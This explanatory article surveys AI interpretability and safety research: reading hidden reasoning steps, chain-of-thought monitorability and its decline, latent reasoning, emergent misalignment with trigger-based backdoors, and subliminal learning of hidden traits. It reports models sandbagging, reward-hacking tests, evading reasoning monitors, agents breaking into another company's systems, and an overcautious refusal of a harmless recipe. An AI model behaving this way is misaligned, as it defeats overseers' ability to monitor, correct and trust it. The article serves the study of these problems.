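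These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The addition example shows that a model's account of its own method can be false, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now an old model.

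### Reading a model's intermediate steps as words

Researchers may not need to trace every calculation if the important intermediate results appear in a readable form. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of these results do. Their title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech while the rest runs automatically.

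Their tool, the J-lens, starts from the model's internal numbers *h* at some layer. The researchers measured how small changes in *h* affected the numbers in the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives each word in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

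*U* is the model's own table for turning its final numbers into scores for the next word. A word scores highly if numbers like *h* tend to make the model more likely to output it at some point, even if the model doesn't output it this time.

So each word has its own pattern of internal numbers. The J-space consists of all combinations of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

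This small part can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In another test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

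The researchers tried this on 50 questions with a hidden middle step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new step in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also built representations of the middle steps without using the lens, and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in only 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers prevented this swap from changing the J-space part.

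This is encouraging for safety because a reviewer could use the lens to learn about a problem before the model acted on it. In tests of Claude's behaviour, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not written that it might be in a test. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

But a model can do a lot without using the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic writes in a summary that most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve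 the J-space.

The lens was limited in the same way on arithmetic, showing that the model had reached 21 but not how it had added 4 and 17. Swapping number words also worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a way the lens does not match. Someone who read only the J-space could therefore miss a harmful habit that ran as automatically as grammar.

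Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model, which supports the basic technique but is a much weaker check on the broader claims.

### Whether models converge on the same concepts

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learned from pictures and another from text. A possible reason is that both kinds of data come from the same world. If capable models all came to represent the world in the same way, a method for reading one might work on others.

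Two papers from 2026 tested the claim on 204 pairs of vision and language models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalibrated the usual measures of similarity, and much of the apparent match in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Strong evidence remained that models increasingly represent the same items as close neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also required the distances between items to match. The tendency for more capable models to agree weakened as this requirement became stricter. Under a very strict version, 90% of pairs showed significant agreement on local distances, but only 40% showed it on the overall arrangement.

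Two people who drew Europe from memory might agree in this way. Both would put Portugal next to Spain and Belgium next to the Netherlands, but one might draw Scandinavia twice as large as the other did. Someone who knew the first map could find her way around a small area of the second, but would misjudge longer distances.

Both papers compare models with one another, so they can't show that models are becoming more like people. Models could converge on concepts as unfamiliar to us as the invisible features that image classifiers share.

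Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that machines will think more like humans as they become more capable. They accept that machines may have seemed to do so while catching up with human performance. But they argue that a machine that surpasses people must be able to do things people can't yet do, so they expect it to have more concepts that people lack. That doesn't follow for every superhuman machine, since one could use familiar concepts faster or with fewer mistakes. The argument fits AlphaZero better, although grandmasters seem to have learned some of that program's unfamiliar ideas.

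### Which concepts might become alien

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. First, there may be many workable ways to divide the world into kinds of things, and the one people use reflects human needs and brains. Second, other concepts may be more useful for the system's task. Third, if the world is very different from how people picture it, a system that models it more accurately will move away from the human picture.

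The pressure should vary with the kind of concept. Del Rivo thinks a more capable system is unlikely to drift away from people's concepts of everyday objects once it has learned them. The best way to recognise a dog, for example, may well be to use the features people use. Drift is more likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. Del Rivo also expects new concepts in specialised activities, just as chess required the idea of a pawn.

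Familiar concepts can take less computation to use, which is one reason for a system to keep them. For example, aiming a cannon doesn't require quantum mechanics. But a more advanced concept can also save computation by turning a hard problem into an easy one, and a system with plenty of computing power has less need to save it.

If Del Rivo is right, interpretability could fail suddenly, just when a system passes human ability and begins to invent its own theories. Even an honest system might then struggle to explain itself, as a modern physicist would struggle to explain electronics to people in the year 500. A dishonest one would find it easier to hide its reasoning.

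The essay offers arguments but no measurements. The addition networks show that people can understand an unfamiliar method. Few people would think of adding with waves, but the necessary mathematics already existed. A system that used undiscovered mathematics would be harder to understand, and the wave example gives little reason to expect that people could.

### Findings that people recognise

Success stories may also make models seem easier to understand than they are. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers want to find human-like concepts and can be too quick to believe they have. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", the name researchers gave to a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative. The name can lead people to assume that the unit responds to irony or faint praise as a human reader would, but tracking sentiment in ordinary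 reviews does not show that it does.

The same bias can be built into a method. Lindsey and colleagues named each feature by looking for something recognisable in the examples that activated it, and they reported cases they could make sense of. The J-lens can return only words from the model's vocabulary, and its basic form can return only words that the model stores as a single unit. If a model had a concept with no human name, the lens would return the closest words or nothing clear, and a researcher couldn't tell from either result that the concept was new.

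The parts that researchers can't read are not good evidence of alien concepts either, because they may contain familiar concepts that the tools are too crude to find, as the multiplication networks did.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving machine concepts new names, so that people do not mistake them for human ones. They also suggest new words for human concepts that models tend to misunderstand. A useful word should cover many cases without being as vague as "thing".

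One method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example pairs a request containing the new word with one response that shows the intended meaning and one that does not. A user can then put the word in an ordinary sentence. Because nothing else in the model changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is left out.

In a first experiment, the researchers asked Google's Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would find it within ten guesses 69% of the time. A new word for varied answers made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

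Another new word stood for what Gemma scored as a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. In one example, Gemma refused a request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, which helped show that it often gives refusals its lowest scores.

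Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma 3. They trained seven words and measured how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each word produced:

share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

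They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. A larger model summarised Gemma's replies to 12 questions, and the researchers used this summary in place of the word. Separately, they tried single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

| Meaning of the new word | Gap closed by the new word | By Gemma's description | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
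| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's ability to describe these new words is surprising because its training included no descriptions of them. Claude, by contrast, gave a false account of how it adds. Fluency is weak evidence that either explanation is true, so researchers had to test both. They could test Gemma's descriptions of the new words by using them as instructions.

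This test is useful but not strict. The description of "wrong answer" was an instruction to Gemma to be unhelpful, leave sentences incomplete or write random characters. Such an instruction will certainly produce wrong answers, even if the new word means something else. The test scored only how wrong the answers were, so answers that were wrong in quite different ways could get the same score.

Most of the seven words also stood for things people already understand. They show that new words can control a model, which is easier than discovering a concept that people lack. One further word came closer to a machine concept. It stood for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. People can't easily judge this by reading. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when Gemma was given a few examples instead.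 It also worked in combination with new words for short answers and answers containing numbers, though less reliably.

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant a one-sentence answer. The researchers had not been looking for this meaning, but when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word. Its median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

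Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for a short answer and people do not. Google made both models, so similar training may explain why they respond the same way. A researcher who saw "lack" in the J-lens would probably conclude that the model had noticed something missing, but the model might only have been about to answer briefly.

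## Written reasoning that becomes harder for people to follow

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers. This text can help produce the answer, unlike Claude's false account of how it did addition. It is usually in ordinary language, so a reader can often see what the model is about to do, and why, without understanding its internal calculations.

If a model does badly on a safety test, a reviewer who sees only its answers may not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. By late 2026, however, several developers were finding their models' reasoning harder to check.

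### Why hard problems need written steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's reasoning appears in its text. A transformer passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers and then produces one token. A later layer's results can reach an earlier layer only through that token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model can't finish it in a single pass and has to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division.

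People can usually read a model's chain of thought because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand it by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property.

Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. This tendency is useful but less dependable, because further training could weaken it, for example by penalizing long reasoning.

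The argument holds only for models that can't reason at length internally and that keep using words in their ordinary senses. The harmful act must also be hard enough to need written steps. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably meet this condition, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, which takes planning. But some harmful acts, such as deleting a company's files, take hardly any planning. Even on a hard task, a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

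In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's own assessment that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running.

### Why training lets the language drift

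Training on human writing and human judgments keeps a model's language close to people's, but the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason often rewards only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) analyse the consequences in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. In the simplest case, the average reward on a question is the probability of the right answer:

P(answer) = sum over all reasoning texts of P(text) × P(answer given that text)

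The wording of the reasoning affects the reward here only by changing the answer. Suppose a model reasons in plain English 90% of the time and in a private shorthand 10% of the time, and gets 80% of its answers right either way. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the shares were reversed, the reward would still be 0.8. If the shorthand led to the right answer 81% of the time, training would favour it.

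Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate fixed examples limits how far its language can move from human language, but that reinforcement learning sets no such limit. The proof shows only that drift is possible. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation when the task required behaviour that training could not simply elicit from the original model. Models trained separately from the same starting model on the same data also developed different language habits, so even a second model trained on the same tasks might be unable to follow the first one's reasoning.

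They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, which would mean that developers have to choose between readable reasoning and the best performance. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning:

drift = sum over all texts and answers of P_human × ln(P_human / P_model)

averaged over questions. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the words people use but is right 99.9% of the time. If the wording makes no difference to either figure, the drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. If the model's accuracy rose to 99.9999%, its drift would rise to about 1.06, although its reasoning had not changed at all.

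Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote the usual faulty reasoning on a problem people tend to get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. But a model could also find new, correct reasoning and write it in ordinary words, as a mathematician does in a new proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that making reasoning readable has to reduce accuracy.

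There is some practical evidence that keeping a model's reasoning readable can make the model less capable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for switching made the text more readable but reduced the model's capability. Bilingual people also switch languages, though, so this may not be a worrying kind of drift.

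### Strange words and unreadable passages

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published transcripts of a model's reasoning that had ordinary words in odd places. Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, lists "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "watchers", "gloom" and "marinade" among them. These words became much more common as training improved the model's abilities. Their meanings shifted with context and never became fixed.

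A reader who sees "watchers" in the model's reasoning might think the model had noticed people observing it, but that interpretation may be right in only some passages. These odd words increased faster on tests of ability, such as hard science questions, than on tasks that bear on whether a model behaves as people want. This pattern looks more like a by-product of learning to solve problems than a code for hiding misconduct, but a monitor that can't interpret a word can't determine whether its use is harmless.

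Some passages make no sense to people. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found by the evaluation organisation METR, in which "Ear illusions" appears on its own line between bits of punctuation. They also summarise a 2025 study by Jose, who found unreadable stretches within otherwise valid reasoning from leading models. Removing those stretches made the models perform considerably worse, from which Sullivan and Koller infer that the models could still read them.

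This inference may go too far. Every token gives a transformer another pass through its layers, so deleting text also reduces how much computation the model can do. A better test would replace the unreadable text with the same amount of meaningless filler. Either result would be bad for monitoring. If accuracy fell, the text would contain information that people can't read. If accuracy held up, the model would be doing the useful work in its internal activations, which people can't see by reading the text.

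### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Some researchers have deliberately removed the words from a model's reasoning. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a model turns the list of numbers from its last layer into one token, and only that token goes back in as input, so a model that is undecided between two next steps has to write one of them. Coconut skips the token and feeds the whole list back in.

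The list can represent several options at once. In one puzzle about invented creatures, the researchers made the model return to words after one internal step, and it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two internal steps, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first choice. A model that had written "lempus" as its first step would have been on the wrong path.

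Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, first on written reasoning and then on versions with more and more of the written steps replaced by internal ones. They compared this with several alternatives, including the same gradual training with the written steps simply removed, or with a blank "pause" token in place of each internal step:

| Method | School mathematics | Simple logic puzzles | Logic puzzles that need planning |
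|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Gradual training, steps removed | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Gradual training, pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on the planning puzzles, but so did the version with no internal steps, so the gradual training seems to explain most of the gain. In mathematics the internal steps helped, though written reasoning was better. Training Coconut also required written reasoning. When the researchers trained it on internal steps from the start, it scored 14.4% in mathematics, no better than answering straight away.

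Later work has refined the method, mostly on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a model to answer correctly while matching, at certain points, the internal numbers of a model that reasons in words. The largest model in that study was Qwen3-4B, far smaller than the leading commercial models. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applied the replacement test to a chess model that reasons internally. Replacing its internal steps with a fixed list of numbers or random noise hardly changed how often it produced a legal move. An internal step may therefore contain little that anyone could read, even with perfect tools.

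According to Davies and Bearman, whose report covers developments through October 2026, no leading model is confirmed to reason this way. Press reports, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed, suggested that its GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its numbers through the same layers several times before producing each token. A model with 100 layers that looped three times could do 300 steps without writing anything. Such a model still has a chain of thought but relies on it less.

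### Why OpenAI can rely less on the text

OpenAI has tried to reward only the results of its models' reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so that training gives the models no direct incentive to hide anything there. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, says that OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this text is now "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons.

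Pachocki's first reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate from what they reward. The second reason is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The third is that improvements in the first stage of training have made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

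A chain of thought can be in perfect English and still reveal less than it used to, because the model relies on it less or has more control over what goes into it. A developer who checked only for strange vocabulary would miss this.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra that September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. A second model reads the reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected its answer. The score depends on both kinds of mistake and is in essence

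score = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that detected 90% of real cases and cleared 80% of innocent ones would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Monitors scored lower on Astra's reasoning than on Sol's for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap was because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on two. In one of those two, a set of health questions, the testers added information that changed the answers Astra tended to give, but its reasoning contained what looked like independent grounds for those answers.

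With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI's earlier post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had called their failure to do this reassuring. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The company is still investigating why the rate rose, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. It notes that the increase coincided with Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning. Models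 may also evade monitoring of their written reasoning, and Astra sometimes did so in OpenAI's tests when instructed to.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests suggested that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI's production monitor reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. If the monitor in the simulation did too, it may have flagged Astra less often partly because Astra's reasoning revealed less. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many serious actions, such as deleting data without permission, are visible without the reasoning, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's.

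Other developers report similar problems. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. They also write that Google DeepMind finds its new Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Each company uses its own tests, so nobody can say whose models are most readable.

### When readable reasoning misleads

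Reasoning that is easy to read may still leave out what produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore distinguishes whether a person can follow the reasoning from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. According to a summary in *TRACE* (2026), reasoning models that used such hints mentioned them less than half the time. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites studies in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut the reasoning short. It also cites studies in which rewarding correct answers made models more accurate without making their reasoning faithful.

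Korbak and colleagues can accept much of this, because their argument is about tasks that are too hard to do without writing, and a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges them more directly. It found that monitors could miss what influenced a model even when the model needed its chain of thought. The study tested only harmless behaviour, and a model could get a perfect score by naming every possible influence. Still, it suggests that a model may need written steps to reach its answer and yet leave out the part a monitor is looking for.

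A chain of thought is better evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A reviewer has good reason to stop a model that writes that it plans to sabotage a program, but she learns less when the model writes nothing suspicious, especially if it can do most of the task without writing out its reasoning.

### Training that keeps reasoning readable

A model's written reasoning does not have to become unreadable. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model without supervising the wording of its reasoning, and the model developed its own style, which uses words such as "premise" and "reasoning" more often but which people can still read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that legibility today is largely a by-product of how developers train models, and suggests rewarding it directly, alongside correct answers.

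Rewarding a model for what it writes risks changing the text without changing the reasoning behind it. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. Rewarding clear language seems safer because it doesn't favour one plan over another, but the model could still learn to write a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out supervising the reasoning, since this might make models safer in other ways, but they want developers to weigh that benefit against the loss of insight into how the model reasons.

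Developers can also act without directly changing the written reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward doesn't match what the developers intended, and offers a partial remedy. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if monitoring gets worse during training.

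These options may reduce performance, and a company that expects its competitors to ignore the problem has less reason to accept that loss. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish five measures: outside access to the reasoning and to details of the model's design, readability, faithfulness, how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring compared with watching actions alone. Each measure has been reported by at least one of the three leading American developers, but none of the three has reported all five. Publishing may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew criticism for it and released the model anyway. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

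## How training in one setting changes behaviour in another

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so what the model learns has to carry over to new ones. Researchers call this generalization. It makes language models useful but can also spread behaviour that nobody meant to teach. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, and that nobody can assume a machine will generalize from human principles as a person would. Two experiments from 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 surprised the people who worked on the models, but only one of the three looks clearly inhuman.

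### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs are superior to humans and should rule the world. When someone asked how to make money quickly, it suggested using violence against people who were alone and distracted. About one in five of its answers to open-ended questions were malicious. It still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the new training had not completely undone its earlier safety training.

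Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what people want. Betley and colleagues found the effect by chance and were surprised by it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Someone who had checked the training data would have expected the model to write worse code, but not to express tyrannical views.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly malicious. This showed that the flawed code alone did not cause the change, which depended on whether the user had wanted the flaw or the assistant had added it without saying so.

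Ordinary testing can miss the effect. Another version of the experiment trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of advice made the model more malicious than insecure code did, though the researchers think this is because they produced the advice differently. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, even though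 a person checking the data would be less likely to notice it.

The effect also appears in models other than GPT-4o. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow training on medical, financial or sports data and found that 27% to 35% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

### A change of character

These results make more sense if we ask what kind of person would write such code. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Someone who puts a flaw in a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, incompetent or joking than someone who writes sound code.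 Training on such examples therefore makes the model more like those characters, and so more likely to say other things they would say.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work. For two possible characters, the odds after seeing some code are

P(malicious | code) / P(helpful | code) = [P(code | malicious) / P(code | helpful)] × [P(malicious) / P(helpful)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and is otherwise helpful. A malicious assistant would put a flaw in 50% of programs and a helpful one in 1%. One flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the probability from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to 96%. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters would supply it equally often, so the probability of malice stays at 1%.

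A real model changes much more gradually, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training is only this kind of updating. But the example shows how training on the same code can change a model's character in one experiment but not in another.

The character account also covers odder cases. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. On this account, the two behaviours are linked because someone who uses those names probably lived at that time.

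Wang and colleagues found evidence for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that splits the model's internal numbers into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models made malicious answers rarer.

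The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is only a score for the model's answer, which provides much less information than a full example to imitate. A model seems unlikely to learn an entire villainous character from so little information, so the character was probably there already. Some of these models wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

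Researchers later looked for the origin of the character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant internal pattern was present before the narrow training began.

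Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, however. *Position* (2026) reports training models on two harmless sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, after which 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Some reported cases of emergent misalignment may therefore be side effects of almost any further training.

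The character account predicts very little if it can explain any result afterwards. Its defenders could reply, for example, that unusual tastes also suggest an unusual character. The objection is weaker against rates of around 30% or the experiments that strengthened and weakened a single feature.

### Whether the change was human-like

The generalization from bad code was unexpected, but it resembles how people judge someone's character. People who found a hidden flaw in a program would also suspect its author of bad intentions and trust him less on other subjects. The generalization does not resemble how people develop their own character, because a programmer who had to write insecure code at work would not start wanting to enslave humanity.

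This resemblance makes the result easier to predict and control. A developer can ask what each training example implies about the person who would write it, and change the example's context if the answer is worrying. Marks and colleagues say that praising children for bullying teaches them to be bullies, and they compare the control experiment to praising children for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches them to act.

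The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues gave the model that had learned from insecure code 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it had nothing to do with programming.

The toxic persona feature can give an early warning of misbehaviour. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while ordinary tests still found no malicious answers. Those answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, so these experiments do not show how well the method would detect an unfamiliar kind.

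### A preference hidden in numbers

In another set of experiments from 2025, Cloud and colleagues used training data in which, unlike flawed code, a reader could find nothing wrong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those sequences. When they ask the student about animals, it shows the same fondness for cats, although there was no mention of cats in its new training data. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

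Quanta Magazine also reports misbehaviour in models trained on numbers with sinister associations, including 666 and 911, which a careful reader could have spotted. But subliminal learning happens most consistently when the teacher and the student come from the same base model. If the sequences contained a code for "cat", other capable models would probably pick it up too.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher has some extra outputs that its training does not use. The student receives random noise and learns only to copy these extra outputs. It is never given a digit or a label, but it still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

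### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this for small changes. Let θ₀ be the list of connection strengths with which both models start. Training the teacher changes this list slightly, to θ₀ + Δ. For a given input, let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each connection changes a little. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the starting model by about

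*J*Δ

The student starts at θ₀, so this is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If training reduces the squared gap, it changes each connection in proportion to how much that connection helps to close it. The student's first step is

*s* = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, one multiplies the two lists of changes item by item and adds up the results:

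Δ · *s* = η|*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the change affects the teacher's outputs on that input at all, the step points at least partly in the same direction as the change.

Suppose the teacher's change came from one small training step towards a goal, such as praising cats. Δ is then the direction in which the model improves fastest at that goal. Any small step that points partly in this direction also makes the student better at that goal, even if the student is only learning to copy numbers.

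A toy model with two connections, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Both start at 0. The model's enthusiasm for cats is 2*a* + *b*, and its answer to a question about numbers is *a* − *b*. Training the teacher to like cats moves *a* to 0.2 and *b* to 0.1, which raises its enthusiasm from 0 to 0.5 and its answer to the number question from 0 to 0.1.

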